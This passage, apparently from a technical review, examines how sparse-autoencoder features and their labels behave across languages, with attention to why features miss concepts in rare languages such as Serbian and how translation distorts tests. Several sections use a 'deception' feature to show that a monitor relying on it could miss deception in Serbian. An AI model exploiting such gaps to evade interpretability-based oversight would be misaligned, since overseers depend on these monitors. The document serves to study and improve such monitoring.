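The way Karne selected the features also inflates the gap. Suppose there are 300 features and the model has no bias towards any language: 100 of the features fire in English and Russian only, 100 in English and Serbian only, and 100 in all three. Keeping those that fire in English and Russian leaves 200, half of which do not fire in Serbian. If the study had instead kept those that fire in English and Serbian, half would not fire in Russian. Karne acknowledges the problem and calls the sizes of the gaps between languages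 upper bounds. The problem does not affect the comparison between alphabets, because neither Serbian version was used to select features.

Karne points out that miss rates rise as a language's estimated share of web text falls. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%. This suggests that rarity matters, but English and Russian are also the two languages on which the features were chosen. The study did not test a widely used language, such as French or Spanish, that was left out of the selection. If the same features missed French as often as they miss Serbian, Serbian's rarity would explain very little of its miss rate.

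Some of the misses aren't failures to detect the labelled concept either. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "historical events" missed the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. It had fired on the English and Russian versions, so the label was already inadequate in those languages.

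This makes the true miss rate hard to estimate. If 100 pairs include 30 misses and 70 hits, and 58% of the missed sentences contain the concept, about 17 of the misses are real. The miss rate is then 17 out of 87, or 20%, if all 70 hits contain the concept, and 30% if only 58% of them do. Karne inspected only misses, in a small sample and as the sole judge, so we can't tell where between these figures the true rate lies. Another limit is that a feature silent on the last token might have fired earlier in the sentence.

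### Is the labeler or the feature to blame?

Karne repeated the analysis with labels from two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. The ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.35 with one model's labels and 1.36 with the other's. Karne takes this as a sign that the problem is in the features rather than in either labeler.

That is probably right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labeler in this study affects only which features stay in the pool. Whether a feature fires on a Serbian sentence does not depend on its label. The miss rate for Latin-script Serbian at layer 53 was 24% without filtering by label and 26% with it. The study therefore mainly measures how narrow the features are, and the criticism of the labels is that they don't indicate this narrowness.

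Misses could also have occurred because the labels belonged to a different autoencoder and described different features with the same numbers. Karne used autoencoders in which 10 to 20 features fire per token, but Neuronpedia lists the base model's 16k autoencoder at layer 16 as medium sparsity, which in Google's scheme means 30 to 60 features per token. The printed examples make a wholesale mix-up unlikely, since a feature labelled "mice" fires on a sentence about diabetic mice and one labelled "airport" fires on a sentence about Timbuktu's airport.

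The choice of autoencoder may also affect the miss rates. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide for users of the collection, generally recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity. Karne's dictionary was smaller and its features fired less often. The study repeated its overlap measurements with other settings but did not repeat its miss-rate measurements, so practitioners who follow Google's advice may see more or fewer misses.

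### Another feature may fire instead

When a feature fails to fire in Serbian, the model may still represent the concept. Karne suggests that a related, more general feature may fire instead. Researchers also know of two ways a more specific feature can take over.

Feature splitting happens when an autoencoder divides one broad concept among several narrower features, usually because its dictionary is large enough to hold them. For example, it might have one feature for deception in English and another for deception in Russian, instead of a single feature for deception. A labeler that reads only English passages will call the English feature "deception", because nothing in those passages suggests that the feature is specific to English.

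In feature absorption, a broad feature fires on most instances of a concept but not on those that a more specific feature represents. A "deception" feature might fire on deceptive text in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic Serbian, because another feature represents "deception in Cyrillic Serbian".

Training can lead an autoencoder to learn a separate feature for deception in Serbian, along with a general "deception" feature that doesn't activate on Serbian. Suppose deception and Serbian are two directions at right angles, and a deceptive Serbian token has strength 1 along each. Two features, one for each direction, would reconstruct the token exactly with activations of 1 and 1. The training penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, so it would be 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the token equally well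 with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, which is 29% lower. The general "deception" feature must then be inactive on Serbian. Its encoder can do this with a weight of +1 on the deception direction and −1 on the Serbian one, since 1 − 1 = 0. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the same solution, because it uses one feature instead of two.

In this example, the model represents deception equally strongly in both languages, but a monitor that watches only the "deception" feature would still miss deception in Serbian, solely because of how the autoencoder has divided up the model's activity. A researcher who concluded that the model has no concept of deception in Serbian would be wrong.

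It is unknown how much of the Serbian gap comes from splitting and absorption, because Karne did not examine which features fired instead. There is some reason to doubt that they explain most of it, since a separate feature for deception in Serbian would reduce the sparsity penalty only on the rare tokens that need it. If one in 400 instances of deception is in Serbian, that slot in a dictionary of 16,384 features is probably better used for something else.

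A simpler explanation is that the feature's response in Serbian falls just short of the threshold below which these autoencoders set activations to zero. At layer 31, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so they would all have been inactive if every activation had been about 9% weaker. Serbian misses exceeded English misses at that layer by a similar amount, 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the 11.6% covers all active features, and those that had already fired on both English and Russian may sit further above their thresholds. Still, slightly weaker activations could explain much of what looks like a failure to recognise the concept. Recording activations before the threshold is applied would show whether they do.

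### Labels from 15 languages

The obvious remedy is to give the labeler examples in more languages. Andrylie and colleagues used a corpus covering 15 languages to label 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one language. Some of the labels are quite specific. Two features that fire mainly in Korean concern King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and others respond to "Thailand" in Thai and "Brazil" in Portuguese.

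Even with a multilingual corpus, some labels omitted the languages in which a feature fires. Andrylie and colleagues give labels for two features that fire mainly in English. One label describes conversational and narrative fragments, and the other describes the structural elements of formal writing. Neither mentions English, probably because the labeler saw only passages on which the feature fired. If all 40 were in English, the labeler could not tell whether the feature requires English or the passages just happened to be in English. It could have distinguished the two if it had also seen similar passages in French or Turkish on which the feature did not fire.

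Labeling a feature from its strongest examples can mislead even when the corpus has equal amounts of each language. A feature that fires mainly in Japanese also responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, and one that fires mainly in Turkish responded to verb endings in Romance languages. Andrylie and colleagues warn that such labels may reflect whichever language activates the feature most strongly. Suppose a corpus has 40,000 tokens each of Japanese and Bulgarian, and a feature fires on 12% of the Japanese tokens with activation 2 and on 1% of the Bulgarian tokens with activation 9. The feature fires 4,800 times in Japanese and 400 times in Bulgarian, but if the labeler sees only the 40 strongest examples, they will all be Bulgarian.

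The labels' scores provide little evidence about whether the labels generalise between languages. To qualify, a feature had to fire in at least 98% of the texts in some language. The test passages where it did not fire must therefore have come almost entirely from other languages, and a judge could often have rejected them just by noticing the language. These features were also chosen for being tied to one language, whereas a "deception" feature is supposed to work in all of them. Among the 540 features, labels tended to score worse for those that fired more evenly across languages, which is a discouraging sign for features that really are multilingual.

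Cost is not a major obstacle. Labelling the 540 features cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45, or roughly nine cents per feature in total.

### Labels from what a feature does to the output

A label can also describe what a feature does when it fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways of writing such labels. One of them, VocabProj, needs no example text at all. It takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

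$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into next-token predictions, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step just before it. A high score means that the feature makes that token more likely. Suppose the rescaled direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the matrix has the row (1, 1) for "war" and (−1, 0) for "table". The scores are 1.4 and −0.8, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "table". A language model writes the label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

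The other method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 short random passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. It tests the feature's effect directly, whereas VocabProj infers it from the weights.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones on thousands of features from four models. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For outputs, the model generated three sets of text, one with the feature turned up and one with each of two other features turned up. A judge then had to pick the set that matched the label, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

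In general, labels based on the strongest examples predicted inputs better, and those based on output tokens predicted outputs better. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually worked better than using any one alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the best single method was 6 to 10 points. In one case, the activating passages were about business competition, while the output tokens were about war. Together they showed that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

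VocabProj is attractive for multilingual work because it labels features without relying on a mostly English corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output tokens to construct inputs for features that Neuronpedia lists as dead, meaning that they never fire on its corpus. They got 62% of those in the model's residual stream to fire, and 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. Most needed only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so the fact that they fired doesn't show that they have a useful meaning. It does show that a feature can look dead because the corpus lacks the right input, and a feature that responds only to a rare language would be an obvious candidate.

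However, the vocabulary has its own language bias. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can describe only what the model's tokens can express. When Andrylie and colleagues applied a similar calculation to their language-specific features, features in earlier layers mostly promoted generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages. In deeper layers, the tokens increasingly belonged to the feature's own language. This method, too, could therefore give an English-looking label to a feature that fires mainly in Thai.

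An output-based label describes what a feature does once it fires, so it does not address the problem in Serbian, where the feature often does not fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels improve when they combine evidence about the inputs that activate a feature with evidence about its effect on the model's output, but their evaluations did not compare languages.

Karne suggests drawing examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences, but leaves both for future work. A direct test would label the same features twice, once from English passages and once from passages in several languages, including passages where the feature doesn't activate. It would then compare the two sets of labels on a language absent from both sets of passages. None of these three studies includes such a test. Better labels would not improve the features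 themselves. A feature relabeled "deception, mainly in English" would still miss just as many deceptive texts in Serbian.

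## How do unequal activation frequencies mislead comparisons between languages?

A comparison between English and Serbian can go wrong if Serbian is rare in the language model's training text, the autoencoder's training text, or the corpus on which researchers test the feature. If the model was trained on little Serbian, it may represent deception only weakly in that language. If the autoencoder was trained on little Serbian, it may lack a feature for something the model represents well, or it may set a feature's firing threshold too high for Serbian. If the test corpus contains little Serbian, researchers will see fewer Serbian firings, even though the model and the autoencoder are unchanged.

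### Counts depend on how much text there is

The test corpus is the easiest of the three to correct for. Suppose that English makes up 43% of a corpus and Serbian 0.25%, which is within the ranges that Karne gives for web pages. The ratio of English firings to Serbian firings is

$$\frac{N_{\text{en}}}{N_{\text{sr}}} = \frac{s_{\text{en}}\, r_{\text{en}}}{s_{\text{sr}}\, r_{\text{sr}}}$$

where $s$ is a language's share of the corpus and $r$ is the feature's firing rate per token in that language. If the two rates are equal, there are 43 / 0.25 = 172 English firings for each Serbian one. If the feature fires ten times as often per token in Serbian, there are still 17. A chart of that feature's firings in the two languages would be about 95% English, although the feature strongly prefers Serbian. Dividing each count by the number of tokens in that language removes the error.

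A feature for Arabic script in a small one-layer language model shows how much a language's share matters in practice. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That may look disappointing, since almost a fifth of the firings were on something else. But the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other token:

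$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.0013/0.9987} \approx 3{,}300$$

If that ratio stayed the same, the feature's specificity would be 99.9% in a corpus that was 20% Arabic and about 25% in one that was 0.01% Arabic.

The 81% also covers a wide range. Only 25% of the feature's weakest firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature fired on each of them.

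### Scoring features by entropy

Researchers who want to know whether a feature belongs to one language often use Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE). They measure the feature's firing rate $p_k$ separately on a corpus in each language $k$, then divide each rate by the sum of all the rates to get shares $p'_k$ that add up to one. The score is the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

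It is zero if the feature fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the feature fires at the same rate in all of them. With three languages, the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

| Invented feature | English rate | Russian rate | Serbian rate | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly Serbian | 1% | 1% | 30% | 0.28 |
| Shared | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1.05 |
| Seen once | 0 | 0 | 1 in 40,000 | 0 |

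For the mainly Serbian feature, the rates add up to 32%, so the shares are 0.031, 0.031 and 0.938. The two small shares contribute 0.108 each and the large one 0.061, for a total of 0.28.

LAPE avoids the base-rate error because it uses activation rates. With entropy calculated from raw counts in the web corpus, a feature that activates at equal rates in English and Serbian would score 0.04 out of a possible 0.69 and look almost purely English.

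The last row of the table shows LAPE's weakness. Dividing by the sum discards all information about how often the feature fires. A feature that fired on a single Serbian token gets a perfect score for belonging to Serbian, and it would have scored the same if that token had been English.

In a large dictionary, rare features can easily look language-specific by chance. Suppose some features fire equally often in 15 languages, but so rarely that each is expected to fire only once in the whole test corpus. Of those that fire at all, about 60% will have an entropy of exactly zero, nearly all because they fired only once. Even five firings are too few, because they can't produce an entropy above ln 5 ≈ 1.61, while the true value for such a feature is ln 15 ≈ 2.71. Ranking the whole dictionary by LAPE, lowest entropy first, will therefore put many of these features at the top.

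### What a minimum firing rate excludes

Andrylie and colleagues guard against this in SAE-LAPE, their version of the score for autoencoder features, by keeping a feature only if it fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in some language. They then assign it to every language in which its firing rate is at least half of its highest rate, and call it language-specific if only one language qualifies. Their corpora had about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language, so a feature that passes has fired at least 4,000 times in some language.

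Of about two million features, only the 540 whose labels were discussed earlier passed (0.03%). These features seem to affect the model's predictions, since suppressing the ones for a given language mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language.

But the 10% threshold also excludes almost any feature for a topic. The invented "deception" feature in the first section fired on 0.4% of English tokens, so SAE-LAPE would discard it whether it worked in one language or in all 15. The method finds features active throughout ordinary text in a language, so it can't show how widely the model shares rarer concepts across languages.

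The thresholds also cast doubt on some of the more striking labels. The features labelled as being about King Sejong met the thresholds for Korean, so they almost certainly fire in nearly every Korean text in the corpus, and most of those texts are not about him. The label probably describes only their strongest activations.

The 50% rule can also label a feature as specific to one language when it fires often in many. Suppose a feature fires on 12% of French tokens and 5.9% of tokens in each of 14 other languages. Only French qualifies, so the feature can count as French-specific, even though its entropy is 2.68 out of a possible 2.71. The rule guarantees only that such a feature fires at least twice as often in one language as in any other, which is a much weaker condition than firing in one language alone.

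Requiring a minimum number of firings would exclude fewer features. If a feature fires 100 times, spread evenly over 15 languages, sampling error lowers its measured entropy by only about 0.07 on average. With 40,000 tokens per language, a feature that fires on one token in 6,000 would reach 100 firings. A minimum of 100 would therefore include many topic features, though 100 firings in two or three long articles would be weaker evidence than 100 firings in separate texts.

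Even a reliable low score doesn't show that the feature responds to the language rather than its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found almost entirely different units for Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters.

### Using activation strength instead

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different score, which they call monolinguality. They take the feature's mean activation $\mu^L$ over text in language $L$, counting silent tokens as zero, and subtract the average of its mean activations in the other languages:

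$$\nu^L = \mu^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{J \neq L} \mu^J$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, which was ten in their study. They calculated the score on 100 parallel sentences per language.

This score needs no minimum firing rate, because a feature that rarely fires has a low mean activation. If a feature fires once in 4,000 French tokens with an activation of 20, its score for French is 20 / 4,000 = 0.005, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking.

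The score conflates how exclusive a feature is to one language with how strongly and how often it fires. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of French tokens with an activation of 10 and never fires in any other language. Its score is 1 − 0 = 1. Another feature fires with an activation of 20 on 60% of French tokens and on 40% of tokens in every other language. Its score is 12 − 8 = 4, so it ranks higher as a French feature even though it fires often in every language.

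Averaging over the other languages can also hide a feature's activation in a closely related language. If a feature has a mean activation of 9 in both French and Spanish and zero in the other eight languages, it scores 9 − 9/9 = 8 for each, close to the 9 it would score for French if it were active only in French. SAE-LAPE would assign this feature to both languages, so it would not count as language-specific.

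Something like this happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers. When Deng and colleagues removed the French features, the model's predictions also became considerably worse in Spanish in some layers but hardly changed in Japanese. The score is therefore useful for finding features that strongly affect a language, but a high score doesn't prove that a feature is specific to that language.

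Neither method handles English well. Deng and colleagues leave it out of their later results because it often behaves differently from other languages. Andrylie and colleagues found that steering with English features had unusual effects, and they suggest that these features are more fine-grained because English dominates the training data of both the model and the autoencoders. Suppose one feature fires on 40% of Thai tokens, while eight narrower features each fire on 5% of English tokens. The two sets cover the same share of text, but a 10% threshold keeps the Thai feature and discards all eight English ones. Someone counting language-specific features would then wrongly conclude that the autoencoder devotes less to English.

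Unequal numbers of features per language can also bias tools that use those features. Andrylie and colleagues identify a text's language by counting how often each language's features fire. They note that this method may favour languages with more features, especially when a text mixes languages.

### Features too rare to measure

A feature that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of never firing in a 10,000-token sample, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905. That chance falls to 67% in a 40,000-token sample and 30% in a 120,000-token sample. A researcher needs about 300,000 tokens in each language to have a 95% chance of seeing the feature fire at least once.

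The same calculation shows that if a feature doesn't fire in $n$ tokens, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. A feature that doesn't fire in 10,000 Serbian tokens could therefore have a rate of about three in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate of the feature in the example.

Small counts can mislead even when they aren't zero. If a feature fires ten times in English and three times in an equally large Serbian sample, the observed rate is more than three times as high in English. But if the true rates were equal, 13 firings would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. The 9% figure assumes that firings are independent, which they rarely are. A feature for Timbuktu may fire five times in one article about Timbuktu and nowhere else, so it is safer to count texts than tokens.

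Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists a feature labelled as Arabic text, especially place names and identifiers, that fires on 0.007% of tokens. At that rate, it would not fire at all in about half of 10,000-token samples. But a feature can look rare simply because the catalogue's corpus has little text in its language. If only 0.01% of the tokens were Arabic and this feature fired on nothing else, it would fire on 70% of the Arabic tokens.

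Large samples can also contain very little of a given language. For another Arabic-script feature, in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 3.1 million tokens. If 0.25% of those tokens were Serbian, which is probably too high for an English-heavy collection, the sample would contain about 7,900 Serbian tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 in every language would fire about 315 times in the sample, but there is a 45% chance that none of those firings would be in Serbian.

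Even the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead features may be too few for a rare language. If 0.25% of those tokens were Serbian, the sample would contain 25,000 Serbian tokens. A feature that fired on one Serbian token in 100,000, and in no other language, would have a 78% chance of never firing in the sample and so looking dead. Rare languages are unlikely to explain most of the dead features, since the researchers expected better training to reduce their number. Still, the possibility of missing such features is a reason not to conclude from a sample like this that a language has no features of its own.

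### Changing the language mix of the model

The best evidence on the model's own training text comes from Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four small models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained another model without any English text.

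Each model's features came from its own cross-layer transcoder, which uses features at one layer to reconstruct what that layer and later ones compute. The transcoders and the tokenizer were trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between the models should come from the models' own training text.

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by entropy, much as LAPE does, on 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens divided equally among the five languages. They also scored it on the 100 sequences that activated it most strongly. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the shared middle layers don't depend on English dominating the training text, at least in models of this size.

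The average is less informative about features for particular concepts, because it weights each feature by how often it fires. A layer's transcoder has 24,576 features. If one of them fired on 30% of tokens and each of the others fired on one token in 100,000, that one feature would outweigh the rest combined. The average could then be high even if every rare feature fired in only one language.

Scores from the 100 strongest sequences were consistently lower than those from the full sample, so features looked more tied to one language when judged by their strongest activations. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap, because a sample of 100 lowers the score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a feature that responds equally in five languages. The gap was largest in the earliest layers, where many features respond mainly to a single token. Harrasse and colleagues suggest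 that these features also fire on unrelated tokens, which appear in the full sample but not in the strongest examples.

The language mix made more difference to particular features. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English failed, and the map of how it reached its answer lacked a group of features for men and women. The group appeared in the models trained on 50% English or less, and adding it to the 90% model's activity restored the right answer. The group may have been active but weak in the 90% model, because the maps leave out features with little effect on the answer. A monitor that relied on these features would have the same problem whether they were weak or absent. Even with equal amounts of each language, the features for this task were more active in English.

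Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% of other languages' specific features are also English-specific in the 20% English model, rising to 84% in the 90% model, and they take this as a sign that more English pulls the languages together. These percentages can't have come from their definition as printed, which requires at least half of the sequences on which a feature fires to be in its language. A feature can meet that requirement for both French and English only if exactly half of those sequences are French and half are English, and hardly any features will be split so exactly.

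After further training the models on Arabic, German or Chinese, the researchers used 10,000 tokens to estimate which languages the changed features responded to. Some features fired too rarely for a reliable estimate, and the charts mark them as such. If the tokens were divided equally, each language had 2,000, so a feature that fires once in 1,000 tokens would be expected to fire twice in each language. Features for specific concepts are the most likely to fire too rarely.

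### Changing the language mix of the autoencoder

An autoencoder trained mostly on English is unlikely to learn a feature for Serbian. Training minimises an average over tokens, so a feature's value is its benefit per firing multiplied by how often it fires. Suppose a Serbian feature would reduce the training loss by 5 units each time it fired, and an English feature by only 0.05. Each would fire on 1% of tokens in its language. If the text is 0.25% Serbian and 43% English, the average benefit per token is 0.000125 for the Serbian feature and 0.000215 for the English one. If there is room for only one, training favours the English feature, although it is 100 times less useful when it fires. With equal amounts of both languages, training would strongly favour the Serbian feature.

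Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary had to be larger to include a feature for a rarer concept. A concept in a rare language may likewise get its own feature only in a very large dictionary.

Firing thresholds can shift for the same reason. Suppose that lowering a feature's threshold would make it fire correctly on weak Serbian activations, reducing the loss by 5 units each time, but also fire on some English noise, increasing the loss by 1 unit each time. A sample of 100,000 tokens of mostly English text might contain three of the Serbian cases and 100 of the English ones, so training would keep the threshold high. If the sample contained 500 of the Serbian cases, training would lower it.

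The usual quality measures would hardly reveal the problem. An autoencoder could explain 65% of the variance in a model's activity overall but only 25% in Serbian. If Serbian made up 0.25% of the text and the model's activity on it were equally variable, including Serbian would lower the overall figure only from 65.1% to 65%.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) directly tests the effect of the autoencoder's training text. For LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it compares pairs of autoencoders with the same design and settings. In each pair, one was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The paper reports 2.1 billion tokens per training set, but its training settings imply about 123 million. The comparison is fair in either case, though longer training might change the result.

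The researchers then used the autoencoders to control which language a model writes in. For each language, they calculated how its average feature activations differed from those of the other languages. They added that difference while the model translated or summarised text, then checked the language and quality of the output. In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders did better than the English-only ones on every reported measure. In LLaMA, they improved quality by less and were only competitive at producing the intended language.

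The study also tested Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders, and found that it distinguished languages less well than the model's own activity did. Steering with it achieved almost nothing. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes this partly to English-heavy training text and partly to the autoencoders' design, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Yet Deng and colleagues found features in the same public set that are strongly associated with single languages. Both results can be true, because a dictionary may contain a good Korean feature even if the average activations of all its features look similar in Korean and other languages. English-heavy training evidently doesn't remove every feature for other languages, but it may leave fewer of them or make them less useful.

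The steering experiments tested control over the output language, so they don't show whether a multilingual autoencoder would have a more reliable "deception" feature. The feature could even be less reliable, because feature absorption might become more likely. Any saving from using a single feature for "deception in Serbian" would occur 19 times as often when Serbian is one of 21 equal languages (4.8% of the text) as when Serbian makes up 0.25% of the text.

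The paired autoencoders are public, so researchers could measure miss rates on both without training anything new. The 21 languages include Russian and Polish but not Serbian.

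## What does machine-translated text add to a test?

To compare a feature in English and Serbian, researchers want texts with the same content in both languages, which they usually get by translation. But translated Serbian differs from text originally written in Serbian, and the differences can change which features fire.

Linguists call these differences translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, traces the term to a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Even professional translators leave signs of the source language, and they tend to write more simply, explicitly and conventionally than people who are not translating.

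Readers often miss these traits, but a simple classifier can detect them. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained one on 2,000-token samples of European Parliament speeches, using mostly counts of function words and patterns of word classes. It separated human translations from original German with 99.8% accuracy. On a more carefully filtered set of speeches, accuracy was 96.7% for German and 88.5% for Spanish. A high frequency of "auch" ("also") was a sign of original German text, while "äußerst" ("extremely") was a sign of translation.

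Paying for professional translators therefore reduces errors but does not remove translationese.

### One sentence in two kinds of Serbian

An invented English sentence about deception might read "Walsh pulled the wool over the auditors' eyes about the $40 million loss." A very literal Serbian translation would be "Walsh je navukao vunu preko očiju revizora o gubitku od $40 miliona." A Serbian journalist would more likely write "Volš je zamazao oči revizorima i prikrio gubitak od 40 miliona dolara" (roughly, "Walsh smeared the auditors' eyes and concealed a loss of 40 million dollars").

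| Trait of translated text | Example | Likely effect on overlap with English |
|---|---|---|
| English word order and idiom | Wool over the eyes, word for word | Raises it |
| Names and numbers left unchanged | "Walsh" and "$40" instead of "Volš" and "40 … dolara" | Raises it |
| Simplified vocabulary | Plain "prevario" ("deceived") in place of an idiom | Usually raises it |
| Errors that change the meaning | "Revizori" (auditors) becomes "slušaoci" (listeners) | Lowers it |

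These directions are predicted from how features work, not measured. The prediction for simplified vocabulary is the least certain. Common words probably activate widely shared features, but if the English original has a rare word with its own feature, such as "hoodwinked", a plain Serbian verb in the translation may not activate that feature.

A worse translation can also have higher overlap. Suppose the English sentence activates 20 features and each Serbian version activates 18. The journalist's version shares 9 features with the English, including the one for deception, so the Jaccard overlap is 9 / (20 + 18 − 9) = 0.31. The literal version shares 13, including features for wool, English surnames and dollar signs, so its overlap is 13 / (20 + 18 − 13) = 0.52. But its deception feature may well be inactive, because Serbian speakers don't use the literal phrase to mean deceiving someone.

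The model might also recognise the English idiom from its literal Serbian translation. The "deception" feature would then fire, and a researcher would record a success in Serbian that depended on what the model had learned from English.

### When the translation changes the meaning

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines exam questions that the DeepL translation service translated into European languages. In one French question, the answer "Wrong" became "Faux", which turns a moral judgement into a factual one. A Danish translation replaced a shorter stopping distance with a shorter stopping time. A Slovenian translation of an arithmetic problem changed feet to metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

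A feature for moral wrongdoing should fire on "Wrong" but not on "Faux", which means "false" in French. A researcher who trusted the translation would count the feature's failure to fire on "Faux" as a miss.

To estimate how much translation errors lower scores, Thellmann and colleagues had language models mark errors in 651 question-language pairs. They then compared the accuracy of eight other models on translations with and without marked errors, controlling for the language, the exam, the model, flaws in the English original and whether the model had answered the English version correctly. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on translations with at least one marked error. GPT-5.2, whose marks agreed best with those of professional linguists, marked errors in 63% of cases, with an associated drop of 6.76 points. Averaged over the whole test, the associated drop is about 4.3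 points (0.63 × 6.76).

The study is correlational, as its authors acknowledge, and the listed controls do not include question length. A long question gives the translator more chances to make a mistake and may be harder in any language. Annotators whose marks agreed poorly with the linguists' also produced similar estimates, which is a little suspicious because their marks may partly reflect how difficult the questions were.

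The translation errors hurt all the models about equally, so removing their estimated effect left the ranking of models almost unchanged. The errors are therefore a small concern when choosing between models, but they can still distort comparisons between languages, because the English original has no translation errors.

Even a few serious translation errors can distort a feature's measured miss rate. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 90% of Serbian texts that contain deception and on 5% of those that do not. If the translator lost the deception in 10 of 100 deceptive texts, the feature would fire on about 81 of the 90 that still contain it and 0.5 of the 10 that do not. The measured miss rate would be 18.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

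A translated test may pair a question with an entirely different one in the other language. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found two such mismatches, both history questions, in a sample of 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. That is under 1%, but a feature study that looks for small differences should check for mismatches before attributing a difference to the feature.

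### Do traces of English make a test easier?

Traces of English could also raise a model's score by giving it familiar cues. Lin and colleagues separate this from the effect of translation errors:

$$\text{score}_{\text{translated}} - \text{score}_{\text{natural}} = C + E$$

Here $C$ is the gain in score from English cues, and $E$, which is zero or negative, is the effect of changes in meaning. If cues add 5 points and changes in meaning remove 5, the translated test gives the right total even though both effects distort it. The two effects can also cancel in a feature's miss rate.

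Nobody has a perfectly natural version of a translated test, so the researchers tried several indirect estimates. In one, a language model translated the Chinese questions back into English, and three GPT models answered both the original English questions and the back-translated versions. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 4.4. But one model sometimes returned no answer, and excluding that model reduced the difference to 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Back-translation also introduces errors, so even a clear difference would not show that the models had been exploiting cues.

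In a more direct test, a language model rewrote 119 Chinese questions to sound more natural without changing their content. If English traces help models, removing them should lower scores. Instead, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points across five models, though the interval ran from −1.7 to 7.1. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions the researchers had classed as high in translation residue and fell by 1.5 points on those classed as low.

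The way the researchers formed the groups would produce some of this contrast even if awkward translation did no harm. They classed a question as high-residue if all three GPT models had answered it correctly in English but at least one had failed in Chinese. They classed it as low-residue if all three had answered correctly in both languages, so the models' scores on low-residue questions could not rise.

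Suppose each model has an independent 80% chance of answering any version of a question correctly. A harmless rewording would then raise the three models' average accuracy from 59% to 80% on questions where at least one of them failed, and lower it from 100% to 80% on questions where all three succeeded. The effect is smaller here because the other two models in the comparison weren't used to form the groups. Still, it's hard to tell how much of the 10.3 points comes from more natural Chinese.

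In an earlier run of this experiment, English-centred and Chinese-optimised models had also seemed to respond differently. The difference disappeared once the researchers fixed a bug that printed the answer labels twice, as in "A. A.", and excluded a model that struggled with the corrected format. In a feature study, formatting the English and Serbian texts differently could likewise create a spurious difference between them.

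### Translated exams and local exams

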